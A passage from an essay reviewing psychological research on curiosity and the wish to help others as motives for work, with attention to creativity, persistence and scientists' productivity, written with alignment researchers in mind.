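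In 2015, Paunesku and colleagues, who included Yeager, ran a larger test with 1,594 students at 13 high schools. They gave online sessions, some about purpose and some about the idea that intelligence can grow. Among the third of students most at risk of dropping out, each kind of session raised the share of core courses completed satisfactorily by 6.4 percentage points. The benefit was concentrated in this group, which makes sense if a purpose mainly helps people who would otherwise stop working.

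These are the strongest experiments in favour of the impact motive, and all of them used tasks that people found dull. They also don't compare impact with interest in the problem itself, which is the comparison that matters most here, since wanting an interesting career is a different motive. They do make it likely that Dev, the invented researcher from the previous section who is bored by work he believes in, would get through more of it than someone equally bored who sees no point to it. They don't show whether Dev would notice the odd result that a curious colleague would pursue.

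### Working with AI

Help can also reduce interest. In 2025 Suqing Wu and colleagues published four online experiments in *Scientific Reports*, with 3,562 participants who did short office tasks such as writing a social media post or drafting an email. Some used generative AI for the first task and then did a different one alone. Their work was better with the AI, but the improvement did not carry over to the second task. When they switched to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by about 11 percent on average and their boredom rose by about 20 percent. Both stayed about the same among people who worked alone throughout.

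This looks like the undermining effect without a reward. Eisenberger and Cameron's point about contrast applies, since any work may feel dull right after an easier version of it, and that feeling may pass by the next morning. The participants had also done only one task with the AI, and the tasks were not ones that people do for enjoyment.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that when people working with an AI are passive in the early, creative part of a job, both their satisfaction and the quality of the work can suffer, and that better writers may lose more from being shut out of that part. For a scientist, that part is choosing the question and guessing at the answer, which is also where most of the curiosity lies. A scientist who lets an AI propose the hypotheses and keeps the checking has probably given away the part that was better to keep.

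Studies of students have found more encouraging results. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which motivation rose under AI-assisted teaching compared with ordinary teaching. But those students still had the assistance, whereas Wu and colleagues measured interest after it was gone. Both findings can be true, just as people can work hard on puzzles for a dollar each and then lose interest in them when the payment ends.

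### From puzzles to research

Almost all of the undermining experiments are far removed from scientific work. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, virtually all of them measured persistence at simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, and many of the participants were small children. Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that tangible rewards tended to harm children's motivation more than college students', so the effect on adults should be smaller than the average. The experiments usually measured what participants did in a few minutes of free time, without the training, colleagues or salary that help to keep a scientist going.

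A salary is probably harmless. Deci found in 1972 that paying people for turning up did not reduce their interest, whereas paying them for each solved puzzle did. Payment for each result, or a prize that everyone in a small field is watching, is closer to the conditions that did harm. Amabile's experiment with poets suggests that just thinking about approval or money can do harm, even when no money is offered.

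The impact motive, though, differs from a reward such as money. A dollar has nothing to do with blocks and could have been replaced by another reward, but someone who builds a lie detector because developers need one cares about a result of the work itself. These experiments don't show that caring about such a result weakens curiosity. The results for praise even suggest that hearing that the detector is useful would strengthen curiosity, if the news came as encouragement.

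The callers are the more useful comparison for someone who backchains. Alignment researchers are mostly in the position of the callers who only read the letter. They have read about the people they hope to protect, but many of those people are not yet born, and no manager can arrange a meeting with them. A manager can instead bring in someone who would benefit more directly, such as an engineer who has to decide next month whether to release a model and would use the detector if it worked. Meeting the engineer would also give the researcher some of the feedback on competence that the end goal can't provide.

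Nobody has tried this on researchers with a comparison group, though it would not be hard. A fellowship programme could arrange for a randomly chosen half of its fellows to meet the people who would use their results. A year later, it could check who was still working on the problem and have outside experts rate the work. The experiment would need about 240 fellows to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, or about 32 if the effect were as large as the one on the callers.

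## Motivation and performance at work

Experimenters can change a person's motive for a few minutes or a few weeks, but most employees have had theirs for years. Psychologists who study work usually measure the motives employees already have. They ask employees why they do the job, get a measure of their work from supervisors or company records, and check whether the two are correlated. This makes it hard to tell cause from effect, but it lets psychologists study adults in real jobs, in large enough numbers to compare interest with conviction and to look at people who have both.

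### Interest, quality and quantity

Cerasoli and colleagues pooled 183 samples with 212,468 people and found an average correlation of .21 between intrinsic motivation and performance. Correcting for error in the questionnaires and performance measures, which hides part of any real relation, raised it to .26. This figure varied with the people and the setting, from .21 among children to .45 in eight samples where a reward depended only loosely on the work.

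As expected, interest mattered more for quality than for quantity. The study then added figures from an earlier meta-analysis of financial incentives by Jenkins and colleagues to compare interest and incentives in the same equation.

| Type of performance | Samples | People | Correlation with interest | Weight of interest | Weight of incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 34 | 8,926 | .35 | .35 | .06 |
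| Quantity | 78 | 185,323 | .26 | .24 | .33 |

Each weight measures how strongly one predictor is associated with performance when the other is held constant. Incentives predicted the quantity of work better than interest did, but they barely predicted its quality. So a laboratory that pays per experiment will probably get more runs of the lie detector on more versions of the same model, but it shouldn't expect anyone to see sooner why the detector fails on medicine.

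The gap between correlations of .35 and .26 is smaller than it looks. If interest were unrelated to performance, 50 of every 100 people with above-average interest in a task would do above-average work. With a correlation of .35, about 61 would, and with a correlation of .26, about 58.

Part of that gap may also come from the way researchers measure quality, since someone has to judge a presentation, whereas boxes can be counted. Across the samples, studies of quality were much more likely than others to use subjective measures, and interest correlated .39 with subjective measures of performance and .26 with objective ones. Judges may give higher marks to people who visibly enjoy their work, and people who enjoy their work may overrate it themselves. Studies of research can't avoid this problem by counting output, because the quality of research is always a matter of judgement.

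More than half of the 212,468 people come from a single study of school pupils, by Artelt. Only 42 samples, with 13,583 people, come from workplaces, where the correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance was .34. Five studies changed people's intrinsic motivation experimentally, too few to analyse separately. In the others, good work may have produced the interest. Cerasoli and colleagues suggest that a dull task may become interesting to someone who does it well. If that is common, a researcher who chooses a dull problem by working back from a goal has some reason to get good at it before judging it.

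Interest also predicted performance less well when a reward depended directly on the measured task (.30) than when the link was loose (.45). Cerasoli and colleagues read this as crowding out, in which an obvious reward becomes the main reason for the effort. A bonus for each result is a direct link, while a salary or a long fellowship is a loose one. But the .45 comes from only eight samples, and the correlations vary so widely that .14 and .77 would both be unsurprising. Cerasoli and colleagues were surprised that interest predicted performance better with some incentive (.36) than with none (.27), and they had no theory to explain it.

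The main problem in comparing curiosity with the impact motive is the definition of interest. Cerasoli and colleagues treated four kinds of measure as one. About a sixth of the samples that reported a measure used the relative autonomy index, which gives the curious Carla and the convinced but bored Dev the same score.

### Interest and conviction compared

Van den Broeck, Howard and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, distinguished between the motives. They collected 124 samples of employees and excluded students, volunteers, athletes and experiments. People who enjoy their work also tend to believe in it, so an ordinary regression can't easily separate the contributions of the two motives. The researchers therefore used relative weights analysis, which estimates each motive's share of what the motives explain together.

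Averaged over 13 outcomes, intrinsic motivation, or interest, had a share of about 46 percent, and identified motivation, or conviction, about 23 percent. Interest's share was more than half for burnout, engagement, job satisfaction and the intention to quit. But conviction had the largest share for performance, and also did better than interest for helping colleagues and doing more than the job requires. Van den Broeck and colleagues suggest that conviction matters most when tasks become tedious or stressful and there is little to enjoy.

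If this holds for researchers, Dev will do his assigned work at least as well as Carla, and Carla will be happier and less inclined to leave. Conviction's lead over interest in predicting performance isn't secure, because the plausible ranges for the two correlations overlapped. But there were signs that weak correlations between interest and performance had gone unreported, and filling them in would widen the lead. The analysis also didn't separate the quality of work from its quantity. Supervisors' performance ratings often reflect whether people did what they were supposed to do, but the hard part of research may be noticing something that nobody asked for.

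Identified motivation also differs from the impact motive, since an accountant can think accurate books important without having anyone's welfare in mind. A meta-analysis of 252 samples by Liao, Su, Ptashnik and Nielsen, summarised in UNSW BusinessThink's *The power of being nice*, found that the wish to benefit others had a correlation of .23 with well-being, .20 with job performance and only .06 with career success. The .20 is lower than the .34 for interest in Cerasoli and colleagues' workplace studies, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of studies. In CUHK Business School's *The power of being nice*, Liao explains that people who act out of their own values and people who act because of pressure or rewards both help others at work, but the first group has better results in other respects. Self-determination theory predicts this pattern.

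Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2016) pooled 191 samples with 51,659 people in *Motivational mechanisms of employee creativity*. They found that interest, the wish to benefit others, and people's confidence in their own creativity each made a contribution to employee creativity that the other two didn't account for. The contribution of interest varied with national culture. In 2026 Banks and colleagues tested the result for interest again on existing data, and FORRT's online record of replications lists the attempt as successful in an entry with the same title.

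So people who are both curious and keen to help should be more creative than people with only one of these motives. That would be true even if each motive helped by the same amount whether or not the other was present. Adam Grant, who led the experiment with the scholarship student, has argued for the stronger claim that each motive makes the other more effective.

### Firefighters and fundraisers

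In a 2008 paper, Grant drew on self-determination theory to argue that the impact motive needs interest to support it. People who enjoy their work can experience the wish to help as their own, while for people who don't, it may feel more like a duty. He measured both motives in 58 firefighters and compared the scores with their overtime. Firefighters who cared more about helping worked more overtime if they enjoyed the work (a slope of .44) and less if they didn't (a slope of −.53). Those who scored high on both motives averaged 33.12 hours of overtime, and everyone else averaged 19.78.

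Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. On a graph with the impact motive along the bottom and overtime up the side, firefighters who enjoy their work would have one line and those who don't would have another. If the effects of the two motives simply added up, the lines would be parallel. Instead, one rises and the other falls. Halfway between them the slope is close to zero, so someone who looked only at the average firefighter would have concluded that wanting to help has nothing to do with overtime.

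Grant then studied 140 fundraising callers. Those who both enjoyed the work and wanted to help raised more money a month later than the others, by making more calls. Interest by itself predicted performance only weakly. Cerasoli and colleagues included these callers in their meta-analysis and list correlations of .19 and .10 between the callers' interest and performance.

Calls and overtime show that people with both motives put in more effort, but a scientist can also put in more effort by staying late to repeat a routine experiment. Grant needed a different measure to find out whether the motives also produce better ideas.

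### New ideas and useful ones

Grant and Berry (2011), in *The Necessity of Others Is the Mother of Invention*, tried to explain why studies disagreed about whether interest makes people creative, as many psychologists believe. Some studies had found strong effects, and others weak ones or none. Interest had predicted creativity more reliably in artwork and writing than in solving business problems. Grant and Berry start from the definition of a creative idea as both new and useful. They argue that curious people look for what is new, because they can learn most from it, but that many new things turn out to be trivial. In their account, people who want to help others try to see a problem from the other person's side, which helps them judge which of their new ideas are worth developing.

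A researcher fascinated by the lie detector's failure on medicine might think of ten experiments that could explain it, which a less curious researcher might not have thought of. The researcher then imagines being the engineer who has to decide next month whether to release a model. Seven of the experiments would teach that engineer nothing, and the researcher, who might otherwise have spent the spring on them, starts with the other three.

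Grant and Berry first tested the idea on 90 security officers at a military base in the United States. The officers rated reasons for doing their work, such as "Because it's fun" and "Because I want to help others through my work". Nine months later their supervisors rated how creative they had been since then, for example in planning for an unforeseen threat or finding a faster way to repair equipment. With other traits held constant, the results fit this equation, where interest and impact are each officer's distance from the average in standard deviations:

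creativity = constant + (0.30 × interest) + (0.36 × impact) + (0.26 × interest × impact)

The last term is the interaction. It makes the slope for interest equal to 0.30 + (0.26 × impact). For an officer one standard deviation above average on the impact motive, each further standard deviation of interest goes with 0.56 more points on the creativity scale. For an officer one standard deviation below average, it goes with 0.04 points, which is practically nothing. (Grant and Berry's own estimates for the two cases are 0.52 and 0.01.)

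The same equation gives a slope for the impact motive of 0.36 + (0.26 × interest), so wanting to help also matters more for officers who enjoy their work. In the firefighter study, Grant described interest as strengthening the impact motive, and here he and Berry describe the impact motive as strengthening interest. These claims are mathematically the same, so if the motives do strengthen each other, the choice of which motive to describe as strengthening the other comes from the theory.

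Next they studied 111 employees of a water treatment plant, again with supervisors' ratings. Interest was associated with creativity when the impact motive was high (a slope of 0.45) but not when it was low (0.00). They also measured whether employees worked because they thought the job important, out of guilt, or for money. None of these three reasons strengthened the link between interest and creativity as the wish to help others did. This suggests that believing the work is important is different from having the impact motive. An alignment researcher, for example, can be sure that the field matters without thinking much about the people who would use a result.

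The employees also rated statements such as "On the job, I frequently try to take other people's perspectives". Those who cared more about helping took others' perspectives more, and interest predicted creativity only in employees who did so a lot (a slope of 0.60, compared with −0.03 for those who did so less).

In the last study, an experiment, 100 undergraduates thought of ways for a local band to make more money. All the students chose a "music study" that earlier participants had supposedly found great fun over a "recording study" that they had supposedly found boring. Half then heard that the music study was full and that they would have to do the recording study, though the task was the same. Grant and Berry also varied the band's need. Half of the students read that its CD sales had fallen by 92 percent and its members were struggling to feed their families. The others read that sales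 had fallen by 7 percent and that the members had successful careers and played as a hobby. Two judges who knew the music business, but not the purpose of the study, rated the ideas from 1 to 7.

| | Band doing well | Band in need |
|---|---|---|
| "Boring" task, not chosen | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| "Interesting" task, chosen | 3.81 | 4.96 |

Interest raised the creativity of the ideas by 0.85 points when the band was in need (4.96 − 4.11) and lowered it by 0.23 when the band was not in need (3.81 − 4.04), a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between these two effects, 1.08 points, is the interaction. Highly rated ideas included playing a charity concert and offering music to video-game makers in exchange for publicity, while selling T-shirts got a low rating.

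### Doubts about the interaction

All three creativity studies found an interaction in the same direction, and all three results were only just statistically significant. Chance alone would produce an interaction at least as large as the observed one about 4 times in 100 for the officers, 4 for the plant employees and 3 for the students, and the usual limit is 5. If the true interactions were exactly as large as the observed ones, studies of this size would reach significance only a little more than half the time, and all three would do so about once in six tries. That could happen, and the officers' result was clearer when Grant and Berry allowed for supervisors who had rated several people. But several results this close to the limit often mean that the true effect is smaller than the published one.

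Detecting an interaction also takes more people than detecting a simple effect, because the researcher is comparing two differences, each with its own error. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction as large as the one in the band experiment, Grant and Berry would have needed about 160 students, or about 650 if the true interaction is half that size. The firefighter study was even smaller, with 58 people. If about a quarter of them scored high on both motives, the average of 33.12 hours comes from about 15 people, and a few who badly wanted the hours could have raised it a lot.

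Overtime is also a flawed measure of persistence. Firefighters usually get extra pay for it, and how much they work depends on their debts, their children and how short of staff the station is. The firefighters who wanted to help but didn't enjoy the work may have had more demands on them at home. The finding that these firefighters worked less overtime the more they wanted to help also conflicts with the experiments by Yeager and his colleagues, in which thinking about a larger purpose kept students working at dull tasks. Those experiments should count for more because they covered far more people and assigned them at random. But they were short, and a wish to help that keeps someone going through an afternoon of dull work may fade over months of it. Even so, the firefighter study is too small to show that a researcher like Dev would be better off caring less.

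Grant and Berry themselves raise a different objection to supervisors' ratings. A supervisor may see little of an employee's creative work, and may think well of people who are keen and helpful. In a 1999 study by Tierney, Farmer and Graen, researchers at a chemical company who were more interested in their work got higher creativity ratings from their supervisors, but they didn't write more creative research reports. The band experiment avoids this problem because the judges knew nothing about the students, but it changed several things at once. The students with the "boring" task had also just lost their choice, so some of the difference may come from annoyance.

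The evidence that perspective taking explains the interaction is weaker than the evidence for the interaction itself. Grant and Berry reasoned that if perspective taking explains the interaction, controlling for it should make the interaction disappear. Instead, the interaction shrank from 0.20 to 0.13 for the plant employees and from 1.06 to 0.84 for the students. Neither remaining figure was statistically significant, but the original ones were so close to the threshold that any small drop would have had this effect. The students also rated how far they had taken the band's perspective after writing down their ideas, so those who were pleased with their ideas may have rated themselves higher. And because the judges rated novelty and usefulness together, it is unclear whether interest made the ideas novel and concern for others made them useful.

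Grant ran all five studies, alone or with Berry. The replication by Banks and colleagues is not evidence about the interaction, because it tested the link between interest and creativity. The larger meta-analyses support the more modest claim that interest and the wish to help are each associated with more creative work. Even that is good news for Anna, who enjoys her problem and believes that it matters. Fishbach and Choi's theory implies that keeping the goal in mind could spoil her enjoyment, but these studies show no sign that people with both motives do worse than people with one.

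It is less clear whether any of this applies to scientists. Grant and Berry leave open whether their findings hold in the natural sciences, where a creative idea has to be right but may not have to be useful to anyone soon. They also expect the benefit to depend on who the beneficiaries are. A person who thinks about only one beneficiary may come up with ideas that are useless to everyone else. It is also hard to take the perspective of anonymous people, which is another reason for alignment researchers to meet the engineer who would use the detector.

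Thinking about the people who will use a result is also different from thinking about what one's colleagues expect. Grant and Berry cite a study by Goncalo and Staw in which groups that valued harmony and meeting each other's expectations were less creative, probably because their members kept unusual ideas to themselves. In a small field where most people share a purpose, a researcher can easily confuse concern for users with concern for colleagues' expectations.

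## Who keeps going: long follow-ups and interviews

Few of the studies so far lasted as long as a year, and a doctorate alone usually takes several. To learn who is still working at something after five or ten years, researchers have either asked people about their motives early on and followed up years later, or found people later and asked how their careers had gone. Most of this research has been on people who are not scientists.

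### Cadets with mixed motives

Cadets who enter the United States Military Academy at West Point commit to four years of study and hard physical training, followed by five years of service as army officers. After that, they may leave. The academy asks new cadets why they came and keeps their answers. *Multiple Types Of Motives Don't Multiply The Motivation Of West Point Cadets* (Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) compared those answers with what the cadets went on to do.

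The cadets had rated 31 possible reasons for attending. MindBlog's *Motivation not improved by multiple motives* (2014) quotes some of them from the paper, including economic necessity (cadets pay no tuition), the prospect of a good job, and the wish to be an army officer. Wrzesniewski and colleagues used the ratings to work out how strongly each cadet held internal motives, such as wanting to be an officer, and instrumental motives, such as wanting the career a West Point degree makes possible. They used the entering classes of 1997 to 2006, except 2003, when the academy had asked different questions, according to Pacific Standard's *Looking for a Promotion*. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski report a sample of 10,238 cadets and a follow-up of up to 14 years in *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation*.

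Cadets with stronger internal motives were more likely to graduate and become officers, to qualify for early promotion, and to stay in the army after their five years were up. Those with stronger instrumental motives were less likely to qualify for early promotion or to stay. For all three outcomes, internal motives helped less when a cadet's instrumental motives were stronger.

*Do you love what you do* (2014), an article for law firms by Adam Smith, Esq., describes the paper's graph of who became an officer. Cadets near the bottom on both internal and instrumental motives had about an even chance. Cadets near the top on internal motives did best, but only if their instrumental motives were weak. If both were strong, their chances were not statistically different from those of cadets with hardly any internal motive. Chance alone would produce an interaction this strong fewer than 6 times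 in 10,000, which is much stronger evidence than Grant and Berry had for the interaction they reported.

The pattern is almost certainly real, but its cause is less clear. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski concede another reading, that internal motives protect cadets from the harm that instrumental ones do. In a comment published as ma.tt's *Extrinsic motivation doesn't work* (2014), a motivation coach who writes as Coach Stevo rightly objected that the researchers claimed harm when they had only a correlation. Nobody assigned the cadets their motives, and a cadet who needed the free tuition may differ from the others in ways that also affect who graduates. Statistical controls adjust only for differences that someone has recorded.

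Coach Stevo also complained that the survey items came from none of the standard questionnaires. That matters less, since curiosity is hard to classify on the standard ones. The academy's survey does have a weakness, though, because one of its two parts used a three-point scale. A cadet who marked every reason "very important" would score high on both kinds of motive while revealing little about why they came. If enough cadets answered like that, internal scores would predict less among people with high instrumental scores, and one motive would appear to weaken the other. Nobody seems to have published a reanalysis that checks for this.

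Staying in the army is also a strange measure of success for someone who came for the career prospects. A cadet who wanted a good civilian job, served five years and then got one has succeeded. This doesn't explain the graduation result as easily, because dropping out doesn't help anyone's career.

### What counts as an internal motive

The internal motive in this study is neither curiosity nor enjoyment. Wrzesniewski told Yale Alumni Magazine (*Success and the single passion*) that the internally motivated cadets did not necessarily love the work, and that some wanted, for example, to become good leaders. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski think psychologists have overemphasized pleasure. Most medical students don't enjoy learning anatomy, and young people who look for their vocation by asking what feels pleasant may turn down work that would have suited them.

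They propose asking instead whether a person wants this result by this route. A keen gardener wants a beautiful garden but won't hire someone else to make it. Someone who wants only the result will take the quickest route. By that test, a researcher who cares only that people stay in control of AI has an instrumental motive, however unselfish, and should be delighted if another laboratory builds the lie detector first. A researcher who would feel some disappointment has an internal motive as well.

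The instrumental motives in the cadet survey were mostly about personal gain, and wanting to serve the country counted as internal, so the results don't show that the impact motive crowds out curiosity. The closest parallel in alignment is someone who wants both to protect people from dangerous AI and to have a prestigious job at a leading AI company, and the cadets' results are a warning about that combination. Grant's firefighters and callers, by contrast, combined enjoyment with a wish to help others and did more work as a result.

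A follow-up of ordinary people gives enjoyment a bigger role. In *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, American adults made New Year's resolutions for the sake of the results. But how much they experienced the activity as an end in itself predicted whether they kept to it over the following year better than how much they valued the results. The same was true of adults in China, and of Americans whose steps the researchers counted for two weeks. This is close to Fishbach and Choi's prediction for Dev, who believes in his work but is bored by it. But people usually keep a resolution alone, while Dev has a salary, colleagues and a deadline to get him through dull weeks.

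### Zookeepers and the price of duty

Psychologists call work a calling when a person does it for its own aims and usually feels that it also helps others. People with a career orientation want to rise, in whatever field. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski illustrate the difference with a teacher whose school starts to reward high scores on tests that she thinks are misguided. She teaches to the tests if she has a career orientation, but if she has a calling, she keeps teaching as before and gives up the praise. An alignment researcher faces the same choice when funders start to reward scores on a benchmark the researcher considers meaningless.

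Studies have found that people with a calling are more satisfied with their jobs and lives, miss fewer days of work, and are more inclined to stay even without pay. The evidence that they also perform better is still thin.

Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, also found that a sense of calling can involve sacrifices. They interviewed American zookeepers, formed hypotheses from the interviews, and tested these in a survey of zookeepers. The zookeepers' idea of a calling was closer to the Protestant reformers' idea of a duty than to the modern idea of finding fulfilling work. Zoo News Digest (2011) quotes the results of the survey, which covered 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Zookeepers with a strong sense of calling found more meaning in their work and identified more with the occupation. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty, to give up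 pay, free time and comfort for it, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard. BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices* adds that the work can be dangerous.

The zookeepers' sense of duty came with both meaning and sacrifice, so it is hard to say whether their motivation was identified or introjected, the kind driven by guilt. Employers can also exploit this sense of duty, since people who feel obliged to stay will accept low pay.

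Bunderson and Thompson surveyed only current zookeepers, so their survey can't show whether the sacrifices drive people out. There are signs from other occupations that they might. Cardador and Caza, whose work the Illinois News Bureau describes, began by observing that teaching and nursing attract many people with a calling but also have high rates of burnout. They argue that a calling stays healthy when people keep up rewarding relationships at work and outside it.

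### Three paths through an animal shelter

Schabram and Maitlis (2017), in *Negotiating the Challenges of a Calling*, did interview people who had left. Their 50 interviewees had worked in animal shelters, where employees regularly have to put animals to death, and all had started with similar passion and purpose. One example in their summary for LSE's business blog is Emma, who always loved animals and thought she had found her dream job. The lack of training and the number of animals killed shocked her. She decided her coworkers cared less than she did, kept away from them, and took in animals at her office and home to save them. Within three years she had burned out and left.

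Schabram and Maitlis found three paths, which differed in what people thought they were bringing to the shelter.

| Path | What they thought they brought | What they did when the work got hard | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A unique gift for helping animals | Tried one position after another, withdrew from coworkers, and sacrificed their leisure and health | Burned out and left for happier work with animals, such as pet grooming |
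| Contribution | Special skills that could change the shelter | Competed for leadership posts and pushed for reform | Felt defeated and left for work such as teaching, nursing or social work |
| Practice | No special gift or skill, only a wish to join the others and learn the craft | Kept learning and took on more responsibility | Stayed, and became leaders in the field |

Only a minority were on the practice path. They started with the most modest ambitions, but some now run model shelters, lead rescue teams or press for new laws, and so have made the kind of changes that the contribution group had wanted. People on the practice path also had interests outside work, such as playing in a community orchestra.

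Backchaining researchers most resemble the people on the contribution path, because both judge a job by what it changes. The parallel is imperfect because people on that path were also sure that things "would be different if I ran the place", so overconfidence may have worn them out more than concern for animals did. The practice group also cared about animals, but their goal was to get better at looking after them, and they could make progress on that every week. Learning to run a clean experiment is a similar goal for a researcher.

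The contribution group left for jobs where they expected to do more good, so their impact motive outlasted their time at the shelter. Leaving was a failure to persist from the shelter's point of view, but it may have been a sensible change of plan if the goal is the total good these people do. Similarly, an alignment researcher who leaves a problem for a more useful one is a loss to that problem but possibly a gain to the field.

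### What interviews can show

Interviews can show what happened to Emma along the way, which a survey at the start and a count of leavers at the end could not have done. Schabram and Maitlis found that difficulties came in waves. People first ran into the limits of their own work, such as poor training, and only later into larger obstacles, such as restrictive laws. Their responses also made things worse. Emma's contempt for her coworkers, for example, drove away people who might have helped her. A manager who knows this can step in at the right time, for example by offering new staff support again in their second year, when the first round of help has run out.

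Interviews can't show how common each path is, because people who agree to talk for hours about their old job are not a random sample. Even if the researchers had drawn the 50 at random from everyone who ever worked in a shelter, and 12 of them (24 percent) had been on the practice path, the true share could easily be anywhere from 12 to 36 percent.

A bigger problem is that people may misremember their motives. Someone who burned out may remember having been wildly idealistic at 25, and someone who stayed may remember having been humble, whatever they felt at the time. Schabram and Maitlis also sorted people into paths by looking at their whole stories, endings included, which may partly explain why the paths match the endings so neatly. To test the idea, researchers would have to ask new shelter workers what they hoped to bring, have someone sort the answers without knowing what happened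 next, and check five years later who was still there. The West Point researchers asked about motives first and counted outcomes later, but they couldn't have distinguished Emma from a colleague on the practice path using tick-box answers.

### Why scientists leave research

Many people who start out in science don't continue. Herbert (2026), in *Empowering scientific performance and health*, cites figures showing that about 34 percent of doctoral students in Europe don't finish within six years. In late 2025 Herbert surveyed 475 doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on temporary posts after the doctorate) in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. On the whole they were confident and satisfied with their work, and saw their motivation as a key to their success. Lack of time and money and the appeal of outside work influenced their thoughts about whether to stay in academia. All were still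 in research, so most were predicting a decision they had yet to make.

*Navigating physician-scientist careers* separates the reasons more finely. *Navigating physician-scientist careers* covers graduates of an American training programme for doctors who also do research, 78 of whom wrote down why they thought people leave that career. They could give several reasons:

- 55 percent named a lack of research funding, or its instability.
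- 50 percent named money, including better-paid alternatives.
- 32 percent named other duties and too little protected time for research.
- 31 percent named burnout, stress, feeling undervalued or finding the career unfulfilling.
- 5 percent, or four people, named an interest in something other than research.

Loss of interest may matter more than these figures suggest, because the 31 percent combines exhaustion with an unfulfilling career, which may be another name for lost interest. The share who had loss of interest in mind could be anywhere from 5 percent to about 36 percent. The graduates were also guessing about other people, and their guesses reflected their own situations. Two-thirds of those who mainly did research blamed funding, and five of the seven in private practice blamed pay.

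The evidence from people who have left is similar. *Overwhelmed and Unnoticed*, a review of burnout among biomedical scientists, reports that 82 percent of faculty members who had quit their academic jobs cited a lack of opportunities for advancement as a primary reason. But leaving a university doesn't always mean leaving research. In *Evaluating factors impacting early career physician-scientists’ decisions to continue research careers*, 49 percent of respondents had considered leaving academic medicine within two years, yet most thought they were very likely to continue doing research. The paper suggests that commitment to discovery and to the impact of their work may explain this, but it doesn't separate the effect of curiosity from that of impact.

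Motives may still affect who stays, even though these surveys point to pay and prospects, because people weigh a poor salary against what they would lose by leaving. Two postdocs may have the same short contract and the same offer from a bank. The one who still loves the problem turns the offer down, and the one who has stopped caring accepts it and tells the survey that the pay was better. That answer is honest, but the first postdoc's interest was strong enough to make up for the pay, much as the zookeepers' sense of calling was. Herbert also cites earlier studies in which strong intrinsic motivation was among the key factors associated with finishing a doctorate, along with good relationships with supervisors and social support.

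Exit interviews therefore probably understate how often interest fades. A research group could learn more by asking its members every six months how interesting they find their problem, how much they think it matters and how tired they are, and checking which answers changed before people left. This would also help to distinguish exhaustion, which some alignment researchers report, from boredom. Rest may cure exhaustion, but a bored researcher may need a new problem.

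## Surveys of scientists matched to their papers and patents

Most participants in the studies so far were not scientists, and the scientists were mostly explaining why people leave research. More direct evidence comes from studies that asked working scientists what drives them and counted what each had produced. Three such studies seem to contradict one another. Among scientists at American companies, those who wanted intellectual challenge had more patents, but those who wanted to contribute to society did not. At American universities, professors who enjoyed and valued research published more. In north-western Europe, scientists with practical aims published more, while curiosity made no detectable difference. Differences in what the three teams asked, and when they asked it, explain much of the apparent contradiction.

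### What scientists say drives them

*Increasing both the public health potential of basic research* (2016) asked 885 biologists in California, New York, England and Italy to rate their motives for doing basic research. Health benefits to society, satisfying one's curiosity and solving puzzling problems ranked near the top, above prestige and money. Among heads of laboratories, those whose work was more basic cared more about curiosity and less about health. However, only 11.4 percent of the invited scientists answered, and those who care about public health may have been more likely to respond.

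Llopis and D'Este (2026), in *Does scientists' prosocial fire fuel research collaborations with external partners?*, report on a much larger group, 10,334 scientists at Spanish universities and public research institutes who filled in a questionnaire in 2016. Eighty percent gave high ratings to intrinsic reasons for doing research, such as the intellectual challenge of solving problems. Fifty-three percent gave high ratings to reasons such as responding to society's needs, and 37 percent to promotion and recognition.

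Knowledgespeak summarises a report by the publisher Sage on more than 1,800 social and behavioural scientists in 96 countries. Ninety-two percent believed that the ultimate goal of research is to benefit society, but only 76 percent thought that their peers believed it, and 68 percent that their institution's leaders did. If the respondents are typical, either they underrate their colleagues or they overstate their own commitment to that goal. Such a statement is also easy to agree with, and a scientist can sincerely believe that research should benefit society and still spend the week on whatever is most interesting.

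Psychologists also haven't settled how to ask researchers about their motives. In *Academic research values*, Kis, Tur and colleagues (2025) proposed 246 questionnaire items about what researchers value, across 11 dimensions, and called this the initial steps towards a scale. The three teams below used only one to six items for each motive.

### Patents in industry

In *What Makes Them Tick?*, Sauermann and Cohen (2010) studied 1,707 people with doctorates in science, engineering or health who worked in research and development at private companies in the United States. Their data came from a government survey with a response rate of about 80 percent, which reduces the risk that especially keen scientists were overrepresented. In 2001 the scientists rated the importance of seven job features from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). Intellectual challenge had the highest average,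 3.75, and contribution to society the lowest, 3.25. In 2003 the same people reported how many US patent applications had named them as an inventor over the previous five years. The average was 3.66, but 40 percent had none.

Sauermann and Cohen combined the ratings of challenge and independence into one score, because both are close to intrinsic motivation and had very similar effects. They then estimated how the number of patent applications changed with each motive, holding constant the other motives, the person's field, experience and training, and the company's size and industry. In this table, the figures for challenge and salary are theirs, and the others are calculated from their published coefficients.

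| What the scientist wants from a job | Patent applications, for one standard deviation more of the motive |
|---|---|
| Challenge and independence | +19% |
| Salary | +15.9% |
| Advancement | +4% (not significant) |
| Contribution to society | 0% (not significant) |
| Job security | −6% (not significant) |
| Responsibility | −11% |

A standard deviation here is modest, roughly the difference between a scientist who rates both challenge and independence "very important" and one who rates just one of them a step lower.

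The estimated effect of wanting to contribute to society is close to zero and fairly precise. Plausible values run from about 9 percent fewer applications to about 10 percent more, which rules out an effect as large as the one for challenge. Holding the other motives constant doesn't explain this result, because the wish to contribute also had no significant effect when Sauermann and Cohen entered it alone.

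This counts against the impact motive, but patents are an odd measure of success for someone who has it. Companies apply for patents when they expect to profit from them. A chemist who wants cleaner drinking water may choose a project that helps many people but yields nothing worth patenting. The scientists were also describing what they want from a job in general, and someone who wants a job that benefits society may think any decent company provides one.

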